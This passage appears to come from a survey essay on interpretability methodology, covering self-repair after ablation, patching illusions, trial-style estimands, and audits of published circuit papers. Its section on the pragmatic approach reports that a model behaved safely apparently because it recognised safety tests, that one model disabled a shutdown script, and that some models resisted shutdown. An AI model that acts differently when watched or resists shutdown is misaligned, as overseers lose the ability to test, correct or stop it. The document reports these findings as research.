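*The Hydra Effect* measured compensation in a seven-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport an athlete plays. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and recorded the logit of the token the model had originally preferred. They compared the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to that logit while all other layers keep their original outputs, with its total effect, which includes the response of later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also break later layers that depend on it, which would tend to make the total effect larger.

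Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from another attention layer that contributed more to the answer, and the rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's logit and now lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models develop backups because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation.

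Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

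Part of the repair comes from the rescaling just before the logits, not from a response by any head or neuron. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough. They also found neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit then falls by only 0.3*x*, and the other 0.7*x* counts as self-repair.

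Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect of backup heads on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact run, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers therefore lowers the logit difference by 0.28 when the backups can change and by about 0.85 when they are frozen.

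Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant head in every measurement of that head in the intact model. Their method therefore ranks each head by how much more its removal matters once the name movers are gone. It places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across twelve other tests, some on a different task, the ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was 0.12.

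The amount of repair can also change with training, which is another reason to name the checkpoint in the estimand. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of head 9.9 increased as the model was fine-tuned on the IOI task.

### Reaction or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a model that compensate for an ablation were already opposing the removed signal, and that ablation merely releases them. On this account, "repair" is a misleading term because it suggests that a component sits idle until something breaks. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

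Ahmad and colleagues reduced those neurons' signal in steps rather than deleting it, going from its normal value to the midpoint between the paired statements and then to its value on the opposite statement. The later units they studied responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a dormant backup would do nothing until the signal fell below some threshold. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Of 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these worked against the signal. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads they could test showed the same proportional response, and all seven worked against the name movers' signal.

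Two other papers fit this account. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the backups were already contributing 0.57 before any name movers were removed, and their contribution grew as more were removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote, even on ordinary text without any ablation. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this reversal doesn't explain the IOI backups.

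The evidence for proportional responses is still narrow. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task at one token position, and chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. They saw no threshold within the normal range of activations, which is more informative than calling the response "standing", because a backup with a threshold would also be fixed in the weights.

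### A patch that works through an unused pathway

A patch can also produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its hidden units *a*, *b* and *c* take the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is 2*b* + *c*, so only *c* carries the signal to the output.

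For an input of 1, the hidden values (*a*, *b*, *c*) are (1, 0, 1). Patching *c* with its value from an input of 5 changes the output to 5, as expected. The second patch acts only along the direction that combines *a* and *b* equally. The two inputs differ by 4 in *a*, and this patch adds half of that difference to both *a* and *b*. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but this result depends on *b* being active, which never happens on a real input.

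Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP to carry the position of the right name in IOI sentences. Swapping this direction between a sentence that mentions Mary first and one that mentions John first lowered the logit difference by an average of 46.7%. Swapping all of the MLP's hidden activations raised it by 8%. The effect of the direction fell to 13.5% when they kept only the part that affects the MLP's output. They conclude that the patch created a signal that this layer doesn't normally produce. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% when they restricted it in the same way.

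Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that in the tiny network, unit *c* fails the same test even though it carries the signal. Patching only the part of *c*'s direction that the output weights act on gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure.

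Makelov and colleagues defended using logit differences because several components send the position signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. They also conceded that the labels in the toy network are arbitrary, since rotating the hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction serve as *c*. The toy network therefore can't settle the dispute. The comparison with the whole MLP is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how one splits the direction.

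If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole component, that is not enough to show that the patch uses a dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, also has a larger effect than patching the whole stream at that point (140.7% against 123.6%). The MLP result is more suspicious because patching the direction and patching the whole layer have effects of opposite sign.

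The 46.7% correctly measures how much a swap along this direction changes the logit difference. Using it to describe how the unpatched model works requires assuming that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, an assumption Lin and Liu call pathway exclusivity.

### Activations that no prompt produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions move activations away from their natural range. It reports such divergence with three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping directions found by alignment search.

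Divergence is harmless to many claims if it lies in directions that don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't reveal. In one of their small networks, adding the average difference between classes A and B to an input from class B makes the network output "A", but for one kind of input this happens only because of a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. In an extended version, the same intervention produces "A" in some contexts and a third output, "C", in others. A researcher who tested only the first kind of context would miss the change. They emphasize that the harm depends on the claim. A change that leaves a layer's output intact can still mislead someone studying a step inside that layer.

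They propose adding a penalty when training an alignment between a network and an algorithm. It penalizes the distance between each patched state and the average of natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the same values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

Grant and colleagues also trained alignments using only a version of the penalty, on an artificial task with ten classes. Divergence, measured as how far the patched states would have to move to match the natural ones, was 0.032 with ordinary training and 0.007 with the penalty. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The alignments trained with the penalty also worked better on a held-out part of the task.

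This improvement is useful, but it can't show that a patch uses the model's normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues say that the penalty reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike and doesn't rule out remaining hidden pathways. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a learned swap can activate a dormant pathway even when the edit is no larger than the natural difference between the two prompts. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a method for telling them apart can't be checked against known answers.

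In the five-attribute template, an unnatural state belongs under treatment because the experimenter imposes it. It is more like a dose outside the range doctors prescribe than an event that happens to a patient after treatment.

### When the output is no longer an answer

After an ablation, a model's most likely next word may be "the" instead of a name. The logit difference doesn't show this, because it only subtracts the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". Ahmad and colleagues' measure has the same limitation, since it compares only the logits for "true" and "false". Gong and colleagues checked for wider damage by measuring how much their ablations changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

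Broken output is the closest match to an intercurrent event in a trial. If the outcome is the name the model gives, a model that gives no name has no outcome, just as a patient who dies before week 24 has no week-24 blood test.

### Five strategies for one ablation

An invented example shows how much the choice of strategy can matter. A model has a logit difference of 3.0 on each of 100 prompts. Researchers remove head H, which has several backups in later layers. The three middle columns show how far the logit difference falls under different conditions.

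| Prompts | Number | Backups respond | Backups frozen | Read right after H | Top next word, backups responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups take over | 60 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Right name |
| Backups don't change | 30 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Right name |
| Backups take over, but output breaks | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | "the" |

The trial strategies then give five different answers:

| Strategy | What it means here | Effect of removing H |
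|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Let all later components respond | 0.7 |
| Hypothetical | Hold the backups at their outputs from the intact run | 1.7 |
| Composite | Count any answer except the right name as a failure | Success falls from 100% to 90% |
| While on treatment | Read the answer before the backups run | 1.2 |
| Principal stratum | Keep only prompts on which the backups don't change | 1.0 |

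Suppose another head, K, has no backups and lowers the logit difference by 1.1 on every prompt. K matters more than H under the treatment-policy strategy, but less under the hypothetical strategy. A circuit-finding method that can include only one of them would therefore include K under the first strategy and H under the second.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) warns that ablation scores come from a network that has partly compensated for the ablation. This is a reason to avoid the treatment policy strategy only if the claim is about the head's own contribution. Someone who wants to know what would happen if they deleted H from a working model needs the 0.7, which includes the compensation.

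The hypothetical strategy requires researchers to say exactly which components they freeze. Gong and colleagues found a further loss of 0.57 when they froze the eight documented backups, and 0.90 when they froze the eight heads that their own method selected. Freezing also creates an unnatural state, because the backups behave as though H were still there. A researcher who removes compensation this way therefore has to consider whether the new combination activates something else.

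To measure a composite effect in logits, researchers could score each broken output as a logit difference of zero. The average fall would then be 0.9, which is close to the treatment policy result, but the success rate more clearly reflects the ten prompts on which the model stopped answering.

In a model, "while on treatment" has to refer to layers rather than weeks. Researchers would convert the residual stream to logits just after H, before the backups can add anything. This would give the same result as the hypothetical strategy if that strategy froze every later component and the final rescaling, because the later contributions would be identical in both runs and cancel out. The results differ here because the hypothetical strategy freezes only the backups, and a later MLP layer normally strengthens what H wrote. Reading the logits this early also undervalues heads that work through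 other heads. *The Hydra Effect* found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

The principal stratum is much easier to find than in a trial, because a researcher can run each prompt with and without H and compare what the backups write. This answers Hernán and colleagues' objection that nobody can tell who belongs to the stratum. The backups will rarely stay exactly the same, so researchers have to define how small a change counts as none, and that cut-off becomes part of the estimand. The result also may not apply to prompts outside the stratum. In the example, H contributes 1.0 on the 30 prompts in the stratum, compared with 2.0 on the other 70 when the backups are frozen.

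### Is compensation really an event?

For a fixed prompt and replacement, a network compensates in the same way every time, which makes compensation look more like part of the effect. When a drug lowers blood pressure by widening the blood vessels, the heart may beat faster in response, and a trial team would normally count this as an effect of the drug. The rescaling of the residual stream is similar. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, much of what the later heads and neurons do is similar too, because they were already opposing the signal before the ablation and the "event" has no starting point.

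A response caused by the intervention can still count as an intercurrent event. Patients often stop taking a drug because of its side effects, and the ICH addendum treats stopping as one. The label is useful if the response changes what the outcome means for the claim. If the claim is about what the model would lose without a head, compensation is part of the answer and the label adds nothing. If the claim is about what the head contributes to the intact model, a small effect could mean either that the head does little or that other components compensate for it well. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head that has a large direct effect, but whose loss the model fully repairs, is irrelevant or is important but compensated for. It can be irrelevant to the first claim and important to the second, because removing it doesn't hurt performance even though the intact model uses what it writes.

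The label is therefore most useful when it prompts researchers to decide, before running the experiment, whether to let later components respond. They can then run it both ways. For the three name movers, they could report a loss of 0.28 with the backups responding and 0.85 with them frozen, and say which number supports their claim.

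## Audits of published interpretability papers

Readers can judge which number supports a claim only if the paper specifies the quantity it measured. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produces a particular behaviour. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their results were not comparable because their methods differed. Several audits have examined how papers word their claims, which assumptions they state and whether their code runs.

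### Wording that goes further than the method

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, comparing each claim's wording with the method behind it. The study used a codebook to assign each claim one rung of Pearl's causal ladder for its method and one for its wording.

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, attention patterns, lists of texts that activate a feature | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
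| Intervention | Activation patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Necessity tests, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method. A probe result worded as "encodes" has a gap of two rungs, and a patching result worded as "the circuit" has a gap of one.

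One claim rested on conceptual analysis and had no method to score. Of the other 185 claims, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%) had a gap. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so the need to be brief in abstracts doesn't explain them. The gap rate averaged 64% across circuit-discovery papers and 35% across applied papers, but the samples were small (16 and 7 papers).

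The main annotator was Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, working under human oversight. Checking 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections for 16% of them, mostly to where in the paper the claim appeared. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then classified all the claims independently. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. They had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. Alpha was above it for the method's rung, at 0.66, and below it for the wording's rung, at 0.56.

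All seven models assigned the same rung to the wording of only 34% of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% according to DeepSeek V3 to 66% according to Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% of claims when given the same fixed prompt as the other models, compared with 53.5% in its main annotation. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of papers, not from the choice of annotator. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that their labels are correct, because they were trained on much of the same literature.

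### What does "encodes" claim?

Assigning verbs to rungs is contestable because researchers use the same verb for different claims. Many write "encodes" when they mean only that a classifier can read the information. Joshi and colleagues' codebook places "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the author checklist in the same appendix lists "X encodes Y" as an association claim. By the checklist's standard, a probe is enough to support "encodes", so a typical two-rung gap between claim and evidence disappears.

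"The circuit" is also ambiguous. It could mean the only circuit that would work, or just the one the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting the 12 claims whose gap depended only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the gap rate fell to 47.0%.

Even when authors do mean that their circuit is the only one, the missing evidence may be a comparison with other circuits rather than evidence from a higher rung. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper, but such claims still count as rung mismatches under their codebook.

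The codebook also gives "may encode" the same rung as "encodes", because the study measures what a reader could take away from a claim rather than what its authors believed. A gap therefore doesn't mean the finding is wrong. One paper used to calibrate the annotators had gaps of one and two rungs, although several groups had independently replicated its results.

The spread between annotators may be more informative than the 53.5% figure. Seven models using the same codebook often disagreed about how strong a claim was. The codebook probably caused some of this disagreement, but one would also expect it if the sentences don't determine an estimand.

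### Whether papers state their assumptions

In Lin and Liu's audit, one coder examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, patching and probing, looking for the assumptions that would make a causal claim follow from the evidence. For activation patching, two of these assumptions are that the circuit contains every causal pathway for the behaviour and that patching doesn't activate dormant pathways.

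| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and name what identifies it? | None do both; 2 make an explicit causal claim without a basis; 8 imply one |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None in a dedicated section; 6 partly; 4 not at all |
| Does the paper test whether its assumptions hold? | None fully; 3 partly; 7 not at all |
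| Does a validation metric stand in for identification? | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no |

Faithfulness is an example of a validation metric. Lin and Liu's coder answered "yes" to the last question for Wang and colleagues' IOI paper, which reports how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour but doesn't state what else must be true for it to be the model's mechanism. The two papers marked "no" are by Makelov and colleagues and by a group studying probes. Both groups wanted to expose weaknesses in common tests, so they had an unusual reason to separate validation from identification.

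Unstated assumptions matter because they can turn out to be false. Lin and Liu argue that early work with sparse autoencoders assumed that an autoencoder recovers the model's own features. In a later study they cite, about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. The earlier papers had no list of assumptions from which readers could work out which conclusions this result affected.

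Lin and Liu's results show that several of the field's best-known papers lack a section on identification, but not how common the problem is, because they picked the ten papers deliberately. Their coding of each paper is worth checking, since they also write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, when the circuit has 26.

For a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They judged that 19 papers used a validation metric in place of identification if disagreements were resolved in the papers' favour, and 26 if they were resolved against them. The lower count includes all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patches have made patching researchers more careful.

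The coders agreed much less about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57% of the papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, was 0.26. They disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu take this as further evidence that papers disclose assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would also produce disagreement. When another coder repeated the exercise, kappa against the stricter codes was only 0.08.

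The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, which is a more serious limitation. They credited none of the 30 papers with a dedicated section on assumptions, but an abstract wouldn't show whether a paper had one. The count of 19 or 26 has the same problem, because an abstract can report a faithfulness score and leave the score's assumptions to the main text. The larger audit is therefore evidence only about abstracts, so the evidence about main texts comes from the ten papers.

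### A protocol for disclosure

Lin and Liu want conferences to add the five parts of their disclosure norm to submission checklists. Authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that identifies it. They would list their assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each. They would have to discuss how their conclusions change if key assumptions fail, and for each core assumption, either test it, run a sensitivity analysis or say what finding would count against it.

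In the IOI paper, the numbered section would list the two patching assumptions, which Wang and colleagues would have to test, and the assumption that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Reviewers could then have asked a specific question about dormant pathways a year before Makelov and colleagues raised the issue.

The protocol would not have required Wang and colleagues to say exactly what they measured. Authors could list all three assumptions without saying whether they replaced outputs with averages or with values from individual prompts, a choice that changed the IOI circuit's score in Miller and colleagues' tests. Joshi and colleagues' checklist covers this better because its first item is the estimand. It also includes the alternatives the authors haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and which models and tasks the claim applies to. A paper could reasonably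 use both, stating the estimand first and then the assumptions.

### A verdict on the IOI circuit

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating circuit claims, gives a pattern of verdicts instead of a single score. Its *Case Study* applies the framework to the IOI circuit.

| Type of validity | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is "the IOI circuit" a coherent thing to study? | Partial |
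| Internal | Do the heads implement the behaviour, or just take part in it? | Causally suggestive |
| External | Do interventions have the expected effects, including in other settings? | Weak |
| Measurement | Are the measurements reliable and calibrated? | Partial |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence justify the proposed algorithm? | Strong |

The overall verdict is "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported", which seems generous given the framework's own rule that a claim is only as strong as its weakest dimension. The list of missing experiments is more useful than the verdict. One is to ablate the circuit and measure performance on other tasks, such as subject-verb agreement. If that performance also collapsed, the heads might be contributing to sentence processing in general rather than to IOI specifically. The 87% faithfulness score also lacks a confidence interval.

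The case study also shows how easily an unstated estimand causes confusion. It uses 87% both for the share of the logit difference kept when everything outside the circuit is ablated and for the share lost when the circuit itself is ablated. Neither quantity determines the other, because the remaining heads can behave differently once the circuit is gone. The case study also reports that removing head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by about 1.2, roughly four times the 0.294 in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The two figures need not conflict, because the case study attributes the larger one to replacing the head's output with an average, whereas the smaller one comes from replacing it with the output on a three-name prompt.

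### What happens when someone runs the code

Reading a paper can't show whether its code does what the text describes. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that runs the code and works through a checklist. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. Ten were repositories from human researchers' papers. AI agents produced the other 20, including 10 attempts to replicate known results.

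More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this doesn't mean that 90% of published findings failed to replicate. The figure includes the AI-generated projects, and a check counted as failed if any of three evaluator runs reported a failure. The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of all checks on average. At that rate, a project facing ten independent checks would fail at least one about 90% of the time. One of the reproducibility checks was for redundant code, on which the agent and human reviewers agreed only 30–40% of the time.

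One human-written repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments reported in its paper, and another contained a notebook file that wouldn't open. In one AI-generated project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the model's, but the agent's rerun gave 0.72. The values differed because the original code had used only the first 20 examples. This is an error in the estimand's population, and nobody could have found it from the report because the report didn't mention the restriction.

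The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, and 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the reviewers on over 80% of judgements. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, with one assigned to each project, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured.

Code can also apply the wrong treatment. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited a program that was supposed to set one head's output to zero in GPT-2 small. The program zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all twelve heads, so it removed a bit of every head. On a word-copying task, its scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a corrected version, and the two versions had no heads in common among their top five. Both programs match the description "we zeroed each head", which is a good reason to publish the code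 along with the estimand.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran Miller and colleagues' circuit-discovery library on the IOI task, varying seven settings. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time. The other six gave 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit under the study's cut-off rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each statement gave the part of the network mainly responsible and how widely the computation was spread.

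The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next, from 28.5%, attributed it to late layers. Some of the disagreement depended on circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the part of the network named still differed in 27.1% of pairs. For random circuits it differed in 38.2%, so the discovered circuits carry information.

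Two auditors who choose different settings could therefore file contradictory documents about the same model. But the settings included the ablation method, the counterfactual prompts and the metric, which are all part of the estimand, so many of the pairs estimated different quantities. The 73.2% disagreement rate therefore doesn't measure how unreliable the answer to a single question is. Holding the metric fixed reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Holding fixed the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference.

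### Scoring three claims by the five attributes

None of these audits checks every attribute of the estimand, as the reviews of trial reports did. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) checks one detail, the token position at which a feature's importance is measured. Researchers often measure the importance of a sparse-autoencoder feature by switching it off at one token, usually the one where it is most active. Of the five papers Noël checked that switch off single features, only one reported the token position. Noël also trained six autoencoders from the same starting point. In one model, the selected token was the same across autoencoders for only 13.9% of features, so measurements of "the same feature" often came from different tokens.

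The table below scores three claims on all five attributes, using the same labels as the trial reviews. It is meant as an illustration, not a survey of published papers.

| Attribute | Wang and colleagues: 26 heads form the IOI circuit | *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*: head 8.6 has the largest noising effect on IOI | Huang: five heads affect copying more than comparable heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
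| Population | Stated: GPT-2 small, 15 sentence templates | Stated: GPT-2 small, 1,000 prompt pairs | Stated: GPT-2 small, artificial four-word sequences |
| Treatment | Stated: other heads' outputs replaced with averages over three-name prompts | Stated: the head's output replaced with its value on the counterfactual prompt | Stated: each head set to zero before the layer mixes the heads |
| Variable | Stated: logit difference | Stated: logit difference | Stated: log-probability of the right word |
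| Intercurrent events | Inferable: the circuit's heads and the MLPs can respond, other heads mostly can't | Stated: later components respond, and the interaction is reported separately | Inferable: nothing after the head is held fixed |
| Summary measure | Stated: difference between average scores | Stated: mean over prompt pairs | Stated: mean over prompts and over the five heads |

Nothing is absent, a much better result than for the trial reports. This is partly because a network does exactly what the code specifies, so a full description of the method shows how the experiment treated compensation, though not whether the researchers wanted to include it. Wang and colleagues describe the backup heads at length, but readers have to work out what assumption about them underlies the 87%. Huang warns that setting a head to zero puts the network in an unnatural state, but doesn't discuss whether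 later heads make up for the loss.

The scores also apply to the quantities the researchers computed, which can be narrower than the claims readers remember. "Five heads affect copying" could suggest that Huang removed all five together, but Huang removed them one at a time. This lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. The evidence that the effect was specific to copying weakened in a larger run, so Huang claims an intervention effect and explicitly does not claim that the heads "compute induction".

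The three claims probably make the field look better than it is. All concern GPT-2 small, where experiments take little compute and the tasks are simple to define. Two come from 2026 papers about measurement itself, where there was more reason than usual to specify what was being measured.

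## Arguments against stating the estimand first

Stating an estimand makes clear what a study measures, but the result may still be useless. Some interpretability researchers would rather judge a study by what it enables people to do.

### Is it enough that a method works?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses a North Star, its term for a goal that would help make advanced AI safe. It then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. If the goal is to detect deception in future systems, the proxy task could be to catch current models lying about having faked software tests.

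The team changed course partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them but found it hard to say what a lower reconstruction error was useful for. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, and found that the prediction was mostly false.

The team's main example of success comes from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it had become good at recognizing them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

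Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Suppose that 90 of the 100 lies in a benchmark include an explicit admission, such as "I should lie now". A detector that only recognizes admissions scores 90%, and so might a detector that recognizes something common to most lies. If a future model admits to only 5 lies in 100, the first detector catches 5% of them, but the benchmark gave no reason to prefer the second. (The figures are invented, but Google DeepMind uses a detector of this kind to illustrate how proxies mislead.)

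The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could diverge from the goal. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the pragmatic approach but asks how anyone would notice the divergence, and who should look for it and when. An estimand would help a little. Writing out the population, treatment and outcome for both the proxy and the goal shows researchers where the two differ, and so what to vary, although it can't show them what a future model's lies will look like.

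The Sonnet result shows how the pragmatic approach can leave the estimand unclear. The researchers wanted to know how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, but they measured how often it misbehaves when they subtract a particular vector. The two rates could differ if the vector also carries concepts related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind doubts that this explains the result, but it also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from talking about being tested without making it blackmail anyone. "We suppressed evaluation awareness" is therefore as ambiguous as "we removed the head". The experiment gives a safety team good reason to distrust the 0% rate, but it is much weaker evidence that the rate they care about is 8%.

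In practice, the two sides ask for similar things. Google DeepMind accepts a prediction of the form "intervention X will have effect Y" as a proxy task. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Such a prediction is already a rough estimand, though it doesn't state a population or summary measure. Lan and colleagues point out that anyone who says a model "steers well" still has to define "well".

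The remaining disagreement is largely about what to spend time on. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The Google DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to patch anything. But another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not extend beyond Gemini 2.5 Pro.

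### Who decides what "truthful" means?

A complete estimand can still rest on an arbitrary label. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that causal inference begins only after someone has defined the variables, and that its mathematics cannot supply or check the definitions. If a researcher claims that an attention head makes a model truthful, someone has to decide what counts as truthful. Likewise, "helpfulness" and "helpfulness that doesn't increase the provider's liability" are different variables.

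The post supports this with interpretability results that later work undermined. One influential study located factual knowledge in particular MLP layers, but later papers found that these locations didn't predict which layers were best to edit, and that edits at random locations could work just as well. This seems to be at least as good an argument for stating estimands as against it. "Where does restoring an activation bring back the fact?" and "Where does an edit change the fact most effectively?" are different questions, and their answers differed without any change in the definition of "fact".

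The proposed remedy is to make subjective choices reproducible. Researchers would describe a variable in ordinary language and have a language model judge whether each text fits the description. People would then check a sample of the judgements, and anyone who disagreed could revise the description. According to the post, publishing this labelling procedure matters more than publishing the code.

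In the comments on the post, one reader asks whether unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without human labels, could make the choice objective. Another replies that researchers still choose the data and the algorithm. The post's author agrees and adds that these methods also need assumptions, such as that the variables are independent. Researchers can judge those assumptions only by checking whether the results look right on familiar examples. The author doesn't think this discredits science, as long as researchers publish their subjective choices with the mathematics.

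Joshi and colleagues agree that interpretability has no list of true concepts to recover, and that what researchers can discover depends on how they can interact with a model. But once researchers have chosen their labels and experiments, some questions have objective answers. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the experiment can't separate them, whatever anyone thinks the words mean.

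An invented example shows how much the label can matter. A model answers 100 factual questions before and after researchers ablate a head.

| | Intact model | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 50 |
| False answers | 20 | 10 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Truthful if it says nothing false | 80% | 90% |
| Truthful if it answers correctly | 80% | 50% |

Ablating the head makes the model more truthful by one definition and much less truthful by the other. Both estimands are precise, and neither is correct in general. The post is right that the framework doesn't determine which to use. But an estimand has to include the outcome variable, so its author must pick a definition, and readers can see which one. A published labelling procedure also commits the author to a definition that readers can see, and it is in effect part of the estimand.

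The objection is weaker for the estimand τ, the average drop in the logit difference when an experimenter replaces head 9.9's output. Code defines both the output and the logit difference. Describing the result as "name copying" is a subjective judgment.

### Guarantees instead of averages

A safety mechanism can score well on average across prompts and still fail on the one prompt that matters. Some researchers therefore want claims that hold for every input in a limited, precisely defined set. Software engineers can sometimes prove claims of this kind, such as that one routine never writes outside its own memory, even though they can rarely prove that a large program has no faults.

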